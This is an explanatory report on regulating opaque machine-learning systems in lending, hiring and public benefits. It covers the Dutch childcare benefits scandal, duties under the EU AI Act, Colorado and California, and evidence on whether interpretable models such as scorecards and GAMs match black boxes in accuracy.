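# Regulating opaque machine-learning systems in high-stakes decisions: audits, transparency duties and what they cost

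## What makes a decision system opaque, and why the law asks for more than accuracy

Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help make high-stakes decisions, which have a large effect on a person's life, such as who gets a loan, a job, an insurance policy or a benefit. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its rules from patterns in past data rather than from a programmer. A system is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because the model is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or both. Lawmakers have responded to such systems with duties to explain, test, document and publish. These duties fall on providers, which build or sell a system, and deployers, which use it to make decisions. An organisation can be both, as when a bank uses a credit model it built itself.

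### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €10,000. The lender built its model some years earlier from training data, the records of 200,000 old loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted. Staff chose the facts about each borrower that the model would receive, called features, including income, existing debt, time in the current job and missed payments. A training program then searched for combinations of features that were associated with default. In consumer lending, the result is often a collection of several hundred small decision trees. Each tree applies two or three yes-or-no tests, such as whether debt is above 40% of income or whether the applicant has missed a payment this year, and produces a small positive or negative number. The software adds up these numbers and converts the sum into a score, which for this applicant is a 9% chance of default. The lender's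 managers have set the cut-off at 8%, so the software refuses the loan.

The lender's staff can read the list of features, look at who is in the training data and check that her income was entered correctly. They also know that somebody chose the 8% cutoff and could have chosen 10%, which is a business decision about risk rather than a result from the model. They cannot easily say why her score came to 9%. With 500 trees of three questions each, a clerk could redo the arithmetic by hand, reach the same score and still have no reason to give her, because the effect of her debt depends on her income, her job and everything else the trees use.

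The applicant sees only the form and the refusal. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes almost the same case, in which a bank's customer does not learn why the system denied the loan and cannot find out whether it turns down a disproportionate share of women.

A high accuracy figure would not help her much. Accuracy is an average, and *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) points out that developers usually measure it on data similar to the training data. A model that is right about 95 applicants in 100 is wrong about five, who may all belong to the same group and cannot tell that the model is wrong about them. A model can also be accurate at predicting biased decisions, as was a program that a British medical school used to select students in the 1980s.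 The program had learned from the school's own admissions files. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the staff behind those files had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and that the program reproduced their bias.

### Complexity, secrecy and ignorance

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity: the kind companies or states intend, the kind that comes from people's inability to read code, and the kind machine learning produces at scale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts her main point that each form needs its own remedy. For high-stakes decisions, it helps to change the list slightly to complexity, secrecy, and the deployer's ignorance of a system it has bought.

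Secrecy is the easiest source of opacity for the law to remove. A statute or a court can order a lender to disclose its feature list, its test results or the model itself, either to the public or to a regulator bound to confidentiality. Organisations object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and could help people game the system. According to Cofone and Strandburg, New York City's education officials give both reasons for not telling parents how the school admissions lottery matches children to places.

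Ignorance arises when a small employer or a welfare office buys a scoring product and receives little more than a score and a manual. Cofone and Strandburg quote legal scholars who found that officials seemed not to understand systems their agencies had commissioned, and so could not explain them in public or in court. The law can fix most of this by requiring providers to pass on documentation or agencies to write disclosure terms into the purchase contract, but it cannot supply the deployer with staff who can understand what is disclosed.

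Complexity is different, because disclosure does not remove it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that even full access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may not reveal why it produced a particular output. The argument concerns models with hundreds of billions of weights, but the clerk with the arithmetic of a much smaller credit model, one of 500 trees, is in a similar position. The law can, however, influence the choice of model. Cofone and Strandburg stress that the organisation making the decisions controls how inscrutable its algorithm is, and that a more explainable one often performs only slightly worse. A rule could therefore require an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, such as a points scorecard. Or it could allow a black box and require evidence about its results.

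### Auditability and the four kinds of duty

Evidence about results depends on auditability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines this as the capacity of an AI system to undergo independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. In practice, that capacity depends on the records and access available to the assessor. An examiner with a log of every application, score and decision, and of each applicant's sex, can compare refusal rates for men and women without understanding the model. If a lender uses a one-page scorecard that any customer could follow but keeps no record of last year's applicants, the examiner cannot make that comparison. Verma and colleagues report that poor records are a common obstacle. Developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional.

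Four duties tend to go under the single name of transparency:

- Explaining a decision means telling one person why it went as it did, for instance that her debt was too high for her income.
- Testing outcomes across groups means comparing refusals or errors for, say, women and men over thousands of applications.
- Documenting the system means keeping a record of where the data came from, which version ran when, and who tested and approved it.
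- Publishing means putting some facts, such as the system's existence or a summary of its test results, where anyone can read them.

A lender can do one of these four things well and fail at the rest. It may give applicants correct explanations yet refuse women at twice the rate of men. Equal refusal rates don't help an applicant if a clerk entered her income wrongly, and she learns nothing from detailed records that stay in the lender's archive. Current statutes differ widely in how much weight they give each of the four.

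Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, such as a regulator or an ethics board, that can ask the agent for information, discuss the answer and impose a sanction. Kun argues that an agent is not accountable without a sanction, however much it discloses.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities ran a risk model for more than six years without properly meeting any of the four duties. The state reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income households. It pays in advance and settles the account later. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counted about 583,000 households receiving the benefit. In 2013 the tax authorities introduced a "risk classification model" for childcare and rent benefits. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines*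 (2021), developers built the model by comparing past applications that had turned out correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. Each month officials manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications. They made every decision themselves, but the system did not show them why an application had scored high.

The consequences of being selected were severe. The junior finance minister wrote to parliament that staff applied the law strictly until the end of 2019 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). They could stop and reclaim a parent's childcare benefit because some information was missing or a small part of the personal contribution was unpaid. Repayments easily ran to tens of thousands of euros. According to Amnesty International, officials assumed without checking that any parent with a fraud label who owed more than €3,000 had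 acted with intent or gross negligence, and those parents could not repay in instalments. People who asked which document was wrong or missing often got no answer. Families lost their homes, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

Two of the model's indicators illustrate the two legal forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment, which European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected trait. The indicator "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" gave applicants without Dutch nationality a greater chance of review, although it could never trigger a review alone. The data protection authority found this use of nationality unnecessary and discriminatory, according to a July 2020 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than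 others without sufficient justification. Another indicator measured the age of a person's citizen service number. It did not mention nationality, but the ministry linked it to nationality in a 2022 analysis. The indicator was barely neutral even on its face, since the ministry described its purpose as establishing how long someone had been in the country.

The model's opacity accounts for less of the harm than the scandal's fame as an algorithm story suggests. Amnesty International itself calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the affair. The best evidence is an internal study by the benefits agency, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model selected nearly 93,000 applications from just over 80,000 people. About 26,000 of the applications were for childcare benefit, and some 5,500 of the people were also officially recognised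 victims. Staff compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks and found that officials had handled both groups in much the same way. When a childcare applicant's reply was missing or incomplete, officials sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases from the model and in only 14 of 197 from the comparison group. In the remaining cases, they cut or stopped the benefit without a reminder. The study found no sign that people selected by the model were treated more harshly.

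The agency was examining its own work, though two outside professors checked the study's design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The agency also did not examine whether the model should have selected these people at all. Someone selected partly because of her nationality could still object to that, even if she was then treated no more harshly than others.

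The number of victims is in doubt. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the state compensated 44,000 people, and sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims. The ministry did not explicitly deny this. The 5,500 recognised victims whom the model had selected are about one in eight of the 44,000, but either figure may include people who were not victims.

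Policy therefore caused most of the harm. If a readable scorecard had sent the same files to the same officials, the repayment demands would have been the same. The discrimination didn't depend on machine learning either. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials used a database query to find all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, and investigated them all. Opacity added to the harm by hiding an unlawful selection rule for years and leaving parents unable to find the mistake they were supposed to correct. Much of the parents' difficulty came from officials' silence, which an interpretable model would not have changed.

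In 2022 analysts compared about 79,000 people selected between 2014 and 2019 with everyone receiving the benefits, and found that single people, low earners and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The agency could have made this comparison itself, because it had always held the information on who was selected and their characteristics. Reconstructing the selections themselves proved impossible. The ministry also did not know where the model's scores had been used. In December 2021 it told parliament that the agency's group fraud investigations had not used the model, but it had to correct this four months later because a screening team had been adding the scores to its assessments. The agency's managers adopted a data protection impact assessment for the model in March 2021, eight months after they had permanently shut it down.

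### The dispute over disclosure

Supporters of legal duties argue first that people like these parents cannot contest a decision if they cannot see how it was made. Cofone and Strandburg add that disclosure lets outsiders check whether an organisation obeys the law and corrects a weakness in the market. Buyers often cannot judge the quality of a decision system even after using it, so a bad one may sell as well as a good one.

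The objections are also serious. Keeping logs, running tests and answering requests costs money. Rivals may copy a model that a firm spent years developing. A tax office that published its audit triggers would help evaders avoid them. Kun notes that disclosure can also conflict with privacy and safety. A lender worried about liability might switch to a cruder model that turns away more good borrowers, or rely on its loan officers' judgement. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that human decision-makers discriminate too, so it is fair to compare these systems with the decisions people actually make.

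Cofone and Strandburg think firms overstate the danger of gaming. They argue that disclosure invites gaming only if the model relies on imperfect proxies for what it is meant to measure, applicants can change those proxies, the change takes little enough effort or money to be worth making, and it improves the score without improving the applicant's real eligibility. A borrower who learns that debt counts against her and pays some off is not gaming the model, because her real eligibility has improved. They also think the case for trade secrecy is weaker when an agency commissions a custom system, because the agency has already paid for its development and the developer does not need secrecy to recover the investment. The seller of an off-the-shelf product has a better claim, but they think even that claim has limits. Trade secrecy normally lasts until a competitor takes the product apart or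 invents it independently, and competitors have little chance to do either with a scoring model that never leaves the lender's servers. These arguments do not address the expense of compliance, which has to be measured.

One proposed compromise is to give different audiences different information, starting with error rates for each group, because these reveal neither trade secrets nor anything an applicant could exploit. If the rates showed a suspicious pattern, the organisation would have to justify itself or disclose more. This suits lending less well than some other fields, because a lender learns which borrowers default but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It therefore cannot directly count how often it wrongly refuses people, which is the error that matters most to applicants.

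## Working out which duties apply to a system

The legal duties of a firm that sells or uses decision software depend on whether the law covers that kind of decision, whether the software influences the decision enough for the law to apply, whether the firm is the provider or the deployer, and when each duty starts. The rules on these points differ between the European Union, Colorado and California. Most of the duties described here had not yet started in December 2026.

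Suppose a German company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a retail chain with shops in Germany, Colorado and California buys it. In each place the chain advertises 20 jobs and receives 2,000 applications. The tool compares each résumé with those of past employees who did well and gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter opens the 100 highest-scoring résumés and picks 40 people to interview, and nobody reads the other 1,900.

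### Decisions the laws cover

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 6 sets out two routes into that class. The first covers AI that has a safety function in a product, or is itself the product, if EU product law requires an outside check. Medical devices and lifts are examples of such products. The second route is Annex III, a list of uses that includes education, employment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, public benefits, policing and migration. The employment entry covers the ranking tool because it includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates.

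According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification depends on the intended purpose the provider specifies. A provider's sales material can therefore change its legal position. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) warns that a provider whose contracts and promotional materials lack a consistent strategy may make its system high-risk by accident. For example, an office assistant that summarises documents is not listed as high-risk, but it could become so if its brochure recommends it for screening candidates.

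The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "consequential decisions" about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. As well as refusals, these can include worse prices or terms that are likely to put the service out of a person's reach. The employment category covers only work that may create an employer-employee relationship, which seems to leave out freelancers. The law also excludes advertising and fraud prevention, so anyone running a model like the Dutch childcare one in Colorado could try to argue that it was exempt because it prevented fraud.

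The California Privacy Protection Agency completed the state's rules in September 2025. They apply to "significant decisions" about lending and other financial services, housing, education, health care, and jobs or contract work, including freelancing. They do not cover insurance or public benefits. The rules bind only businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy act, which are broadly those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million or with personal data on at least 100,000 Californians. They do not apply to a welfare office, because it is not a business. The retail chain's hiring is a covered decision in all three places.

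### How much influence is enough

Under the AI Act, a tool on the list can be high-risk even if a person makes every final decision. *Article 6* makes exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome. These systems include tools that improve the result of work a person has already finished, or that do a preparatory task. Software that puts résumés into a common format might qualify. But the exceptions never apply to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict performance at work. The ranking tool does this, so it stays high-risk however careful the recruiter is. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database.

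For Colorado's law to apply, the software must "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The statute gives ranking and scoring as examples. The retail chain's tool meets both conditions. A tool that only summarises or organises information for a person to read is generally outside the law. This distinction may be hard to maintain, because a program that condenses each résumé to three lines can ruin an applicant's chances by leaving out her best job, even if it never scores her. The attorney general may issue rules with presumptions and examples to clarify what "materially influence" means.

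California's threshold is much higher. Its rules cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitated" human decisions, but the agency dropped this in 2025 after businesses objected. That draft would probably have covered the ranking tool even if a recruiter reviewed its output carefully. Under the final rules, the tool is out of scope if the recruiter's review meets the test for human involvement, and the chain owes applicants no notice, opt-out or access under the ADMT rules.

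The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Article 22 generally protects people from "solely" automated decisions that change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. A firm could once hope to avoid this rule by having a person sign off each result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, when it held that an automated score from the German credit bureau SCHUFA was itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to the ranking tool's scores.

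The recruiter made the decision only for the 100 people whose résumés she opened. The score alone decided the other 1,900 applications, so California's rules should apply to them, even though the chain might say that its recruiter makes the hiring decisions because she chooses whom to interview. If the chain had her click "confirm" on each of the 1,900 rejections, this would take a little over five hours at ten seconds each. Reading each application for five minutes would take about 158 hours, or four working weeks, and would cancel much of the saving the chain bought the tool to achieve.

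Clicking "confirm" does not meet California's definition of human involvement. But the chain decides for itself whether the recruiter is involved, and if it decides that she is, it sends no notice. Applicants who don't know about the tool are unlikely to complain about it. With a nominal reviewer, a tool can therefore go unregulated in practice even though the law covers it. An inspector could test the chain's claim by checking how long the recruiter spent on each file and how often she departed from the ranking, if the chain had kept those records.

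| Law | Trigger | Recruiter studies every application | Recruiter only clicks "confirm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Use listed in Annex III, with profiling | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | "Materially influence" | Probably covered | Covered |
| California ADMT rules | "Replace" or "substantially replace" | Not covered | Covered, but the firm judges this itself |
| GDPR Article 22 | "Solely" automated | Probably not covered | Probably covered |

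Colorado's older privacy statute has an intermediate category, "human reviewed" processing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that people can opt out of certain profiling if the processing is "solely automated" or "human reviewed", but that a firm may refuse if it is "human involved". A firm therefore cannot refuse an opt-out just because an employee made a quick check. The statute does not protect job applicants, so it does not help the people the chain rejected.

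### What the provider and the deployer owe

In the example, the German company is the provider and the retail chain is the deployer, but these roles can change. Under the AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system that wasn't high-risk for a high-risk use. If the chain replaced the ranking tool with a general-purpose chatbot to score résumés, it could take on all the duties of a provider.

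Those duties apply throughout the system's life. The provider must run a risk-management process, which for this tool might mean checking whether it marks people down for career breaks and correcting that. The provider must also ensure that the training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias. The system must log events automatically. The provider also writes technical documentation for regulators, and instructions that tell deployers how accurate the system is and where it is likely to fail. It must design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its limits and override it.

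A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, before it is sold. Providers of hiring tools do this assessment themselves. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body. The provider then registers the system, monitors its performance and reports serious incidents. These duties produce a large file on each system, but no independent person has to read a hiring tool's file before the tool starts ranking applicants.

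The chain's own duties are lighter. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to intervene, and make sure any data it supplies suits the system's purpose. It must also watch for problems, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell its workforce and the applicants that it uses the system. Public bodies, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

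Colorado's 2024 Act was closer to the European model. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required deployers to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and formed a working group to propose changes. On 14 May 2026 he signed SB 26-189, which repealed these duties before they took effect and replaced them with duties to inform people.

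Developers, Colorado's word for providers, must give deployers a description of the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limits, and tell them about important updates. The chain must tell applicants that it uses the tool, but a prominent notice or link on its careers page is enough. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the chain has 30 days to send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the tool's part in it, with instructions for requesting more information. The applicant can then request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. Lenders can use the refusal notice they already send under federal law if it also contains what Colorado requires.

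A rejected applicant can also have factual errors in her data corrected, though not the score itself, and can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and may not default to the software's output. But the chain has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the statute does not define. An employer with 1,980 rejected applicants might well argue that it cannot reread their applications.

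The most important duty Colorado dropped is the duty to look for discrimination. SB 26-189 does not require either company to test whether the tool ranks women or older people lower. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies, and courts are to divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. But an applicant who wants to sue needs evidence of a pattern, and the notices cover only her own case.

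Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If he thinks a firm can fix a violation, he must normally give it 60 days to do so before suing. This requirement expires in 2030. Both companies must keep compliance records for at least three years. For the budget year 2026–27, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time post. The law is in force for only half of that year, but the department is still unlikely to inspect many firms that nobody has complained about.

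California places most of its duties on the business that uses the technology. If the rules cover the chain's tool, the chain must tell applicants beforehand what it uses the tool for, how the tool works, and what will happen if they opt out. Applicants can also ask afterwards how the tool processed their data and how the chain used the result. The chain does not have to disclose trade secrets.

Exceptions weaken the right to opt out. A business need not offer it if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. A business also need not offer it in hiring if it uses the tool only to assess how well people would do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Most sellers of hiring software would say their product qualifies, but a business that relies on this exception needs some evidence that its tool works and does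 not discriminate, which gives it a reason to test. California separately requires a risk assessment, due by the end of 2027 for uses that began before 2026.

### The European delay

The AI Act's duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

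Legislators gave two main reasons. The technical standards that tell providers in detail how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Starting anyway, they argued, would have raised costs too much. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint their authorities, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists only five of the 27 that had notified the Commission of their central contact point, and three more whose appointments awaited a final national decision. Missing authorities mainly affect enforcement, though, because a company that assesses its own hiring tool can do so without them. The lack of standards is the stronger reason. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies, but without one it has to guess what "sufficiently representative" data means.

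The Commission had wanted the duties to start when the standards were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Firms can plan around these, but the duties will now begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to finish them.

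The main objection to the delay is that people lose 16 months of protection while firms go on using the systems. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the delay and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

The treatment of older systems strengthens the objection. For a system on the market before the new date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus extends this exemption to every unit of the same type and model. The German company could therefore sell its ranking tool to one customer in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Frequent updates would limit the advantage, since a significant design change triggers the duties, but how much retraining counts as significant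 is open to argument. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

It is less clear whether the right to an explanation was postponed too. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III significantly and adversely affects them. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says the right follows the postponed timetable in practice.

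The second view is more convincing because Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, is in the postponed part. A claimant could answer that Annex III already lists hiring software, but she would still face the provision on older systems, which limits the application of the whole Act, including Article 86. Every tool in use in December 2026 counts as an older system under that provision. An applicant whom the chain rejects in Germany therefore probably has no right under Article 86 today, and she may not have one in 2028 either if the chain keeps using the same unchanged tool.

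For now she has to rely on the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The GDPR may change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission has proposed amendments, which Parliament and the Council were still negotiating in August 2026.

### Colorado, California and the federal government

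Colorado's 2024 Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but the AI company xAI asked a federal court to block it. The attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing it, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court issued an order against enforcement on 27 April.

The order still applies after the repeal because it also covers any law that replaced the 2024 Act in the same legislative session. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the attorney general may not act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a new motion from xAI. The company had until 11 June to file that motion. SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the court blocks it. If the court ruled against xAI on 1 March 2027, for instance, the attorney general could not act against the chain for failing to send a notice in January.

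The attorney general must also adopt rules on what the notices after a refusal should contain and how correction and human review should work. His deadline is 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin, so firms may have little or no time to prepare once the rules are final. California's ADMT duties begin on the same day for businesses that already use such tools, but firms there have had the final text since September 2025.

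The federal government has tried to override state laws of this kind. A budget bill in 2025 included a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) describes the order as a complication for businesses in Colorado. But only Congress or a court can displace a state statute, not an executive order, and Congress had passed no general override by early December 2026. The retail chain therefore has to prepare for 1 January in both states.

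## Choosing between a readable model and a black box

None of the laws described above requires a lender or an employer to use a particular kind of model, but the choice affects how hard it is to comply with them. If staff can follow a model's whole calculation, they can take the reasons for a refusal directly from it, and an inspector can recheck a decision by hand. With a black box, they need a separate method to estimate the reasons, and the estimate may be wrong. Comparing refusal rates for men and women takes about the same work with either kind of model.

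### From points cards to boosted trees

The simplest interpretable models are points cards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reproduces one that predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 years old at release. Being 40 or older takes a point off. The total corresponds to a risk:

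| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Suppose a 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, applies for parole. He gets one point for his record and one for his age, and a score of 2 means a risk of 73.1%. If one of the arrests was really someone else's, he can work out that his score should be 1 and his risk 50%. He can also see that the scorecard ignores the seriousness of his latest offence, so the parole board has to consider that separately. A computer chose the items and points from past records, but anyone can add up the score by hand. Lenders' scorecards work the same way, with points for things like debt and missed payments.

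A generalised additive model, or GAM, has curves instead of points. Each feature has its own curve, and the model adds up the values it reads from them:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(time in job) + …

A clerk handling the woman's application for a €10,000 loan could look up her debt on the debt curve and see how much it added to her risk. The curve can bend, so debt might matter little below 30% of income and a lot above 40%. A popular version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), can also include a few charts for pairs of features, such as debt and income.

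Boosted trees are the black box from the earlier loan example. The training program builds the trees one after another, and each tree corrects errors left by the previous ones. This makes the model more flexible than a GAM, but it has no single curve for debt that a clerk could look up.

A GAM is less readable than a points card. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, distinguish models that a person can work through as a whole from models whose parts a person can read one at a time. GAMs are the second kind, and even their parts can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says the charts for pairs of features are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike therefore forces each chart into one simple shape. On six datasets, the resulting models were nearly as accurate as GAMs with unrestricted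 pairs.

The curves in a generalized additive model (GAM) also describe only how the model calculates its scores. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) shows that different programs for fitting GAMs can lead to different conclusions about the same data. A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that her debt raised her risk score, but it should not conclude from the curve that debt causes default.

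### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, the belief that leads people to accept these flawed explanations. Rudin argues that there is often no significant difference in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age, income or the number of missed payments.

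The best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 facts about each person. A program called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, for a short list of rules, and produced one that predicts arrest within two years if any of these applies:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
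- the person has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS had similar accuracy and similar rates of both kinds of error. To keep the list short, CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

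The comparison is weaker evidence against complex models than its fame suggests, because COMPAS is secret rather than complex. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The result shows that Broward County's courts gained no accuracy by paying for a secret model. It does not show how boosted trees would have done, though Rudin cites other research in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones. The rule list also uses sex, which a lender generally may not do, but anyone who reads the list can see that it does.

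Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors. If each answer on a form has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will have at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three answers.

Rudin's evidence from lending comes from a contest that the credit-scoring company FICO held in 2018. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead. It won a prize, and the interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes. In an earlier project on New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results to find faults in the data and then correcting them. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because they compare models on fixed data.

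Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time, and that a company selling predictions may lose its income if customers can copy the model onto a card. Researchers in credit scoring also dispute the claim about accuracy. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) says that lenders face a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, because tree ensembles predict better than traditional logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights.

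### How large the accuracy gap is

Both claims can be checked against recent benchmarks. These mostly use a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The figures below come from *TabArena* (Erickson et al., 2025), which tested 16 models on 51 tabular datasets, meaning data in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. Each figure is the model's best result across three training settings.

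| What the model predicts | Linear model | Readable EBM | Best boosted trees | Best of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment trouble (GiveMeSomeCredit) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Credit risk (German credit data) | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Employees changing jobs | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.874 |
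| Buying an insurance policy | 0.737 | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Employees' access rights at Amazon | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 | 0.883 |

On the three credit datasets, the EBM is between 0.002 and 0.006 behind the best model. The gap on the German dataset is well within the variation between test samples, which is about 0.02. The linear model is much further behind, and in the first two rows the EBM closes about nine-tenths of the gap between the linear model and the best one. Researchers disagree about credit scoring largely because some compare boosted trees with logistic regression and find a real trade-off, while others compare them with modern GAMs and find very little.

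The gap can be large. On the Amazon data, the EBM does worse than even the linear model. Its typical error is 20% higher than the best model's when predicting diamond prices and 80% higher when predicting the noise an aircraft wing section makes. Yet for medical insurance expenses, its error is slightly lower than any other single model's. A lender or insurer therefore has to measure the gap on its own data.

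Other comparisons have found similar results. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven GAMs against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its interpretable neural network equalled boosted trees on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. But black boxes are also improving. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists several newer ones now run on the TabArena benchmark, so the last column of the table may understate the performance of the best black boxes.

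A lender that wants an interpretable model can't know in advance which type will work best. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and methods that search for a formula did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, they found no stable ranking, and a dataset's properties did not predict which method would do best. The methods that do the most to keep a model short also took much longer to train. This takes up analysts' time, but the expense is small compared with the sums at stake in lending.

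### Why many models do equally well

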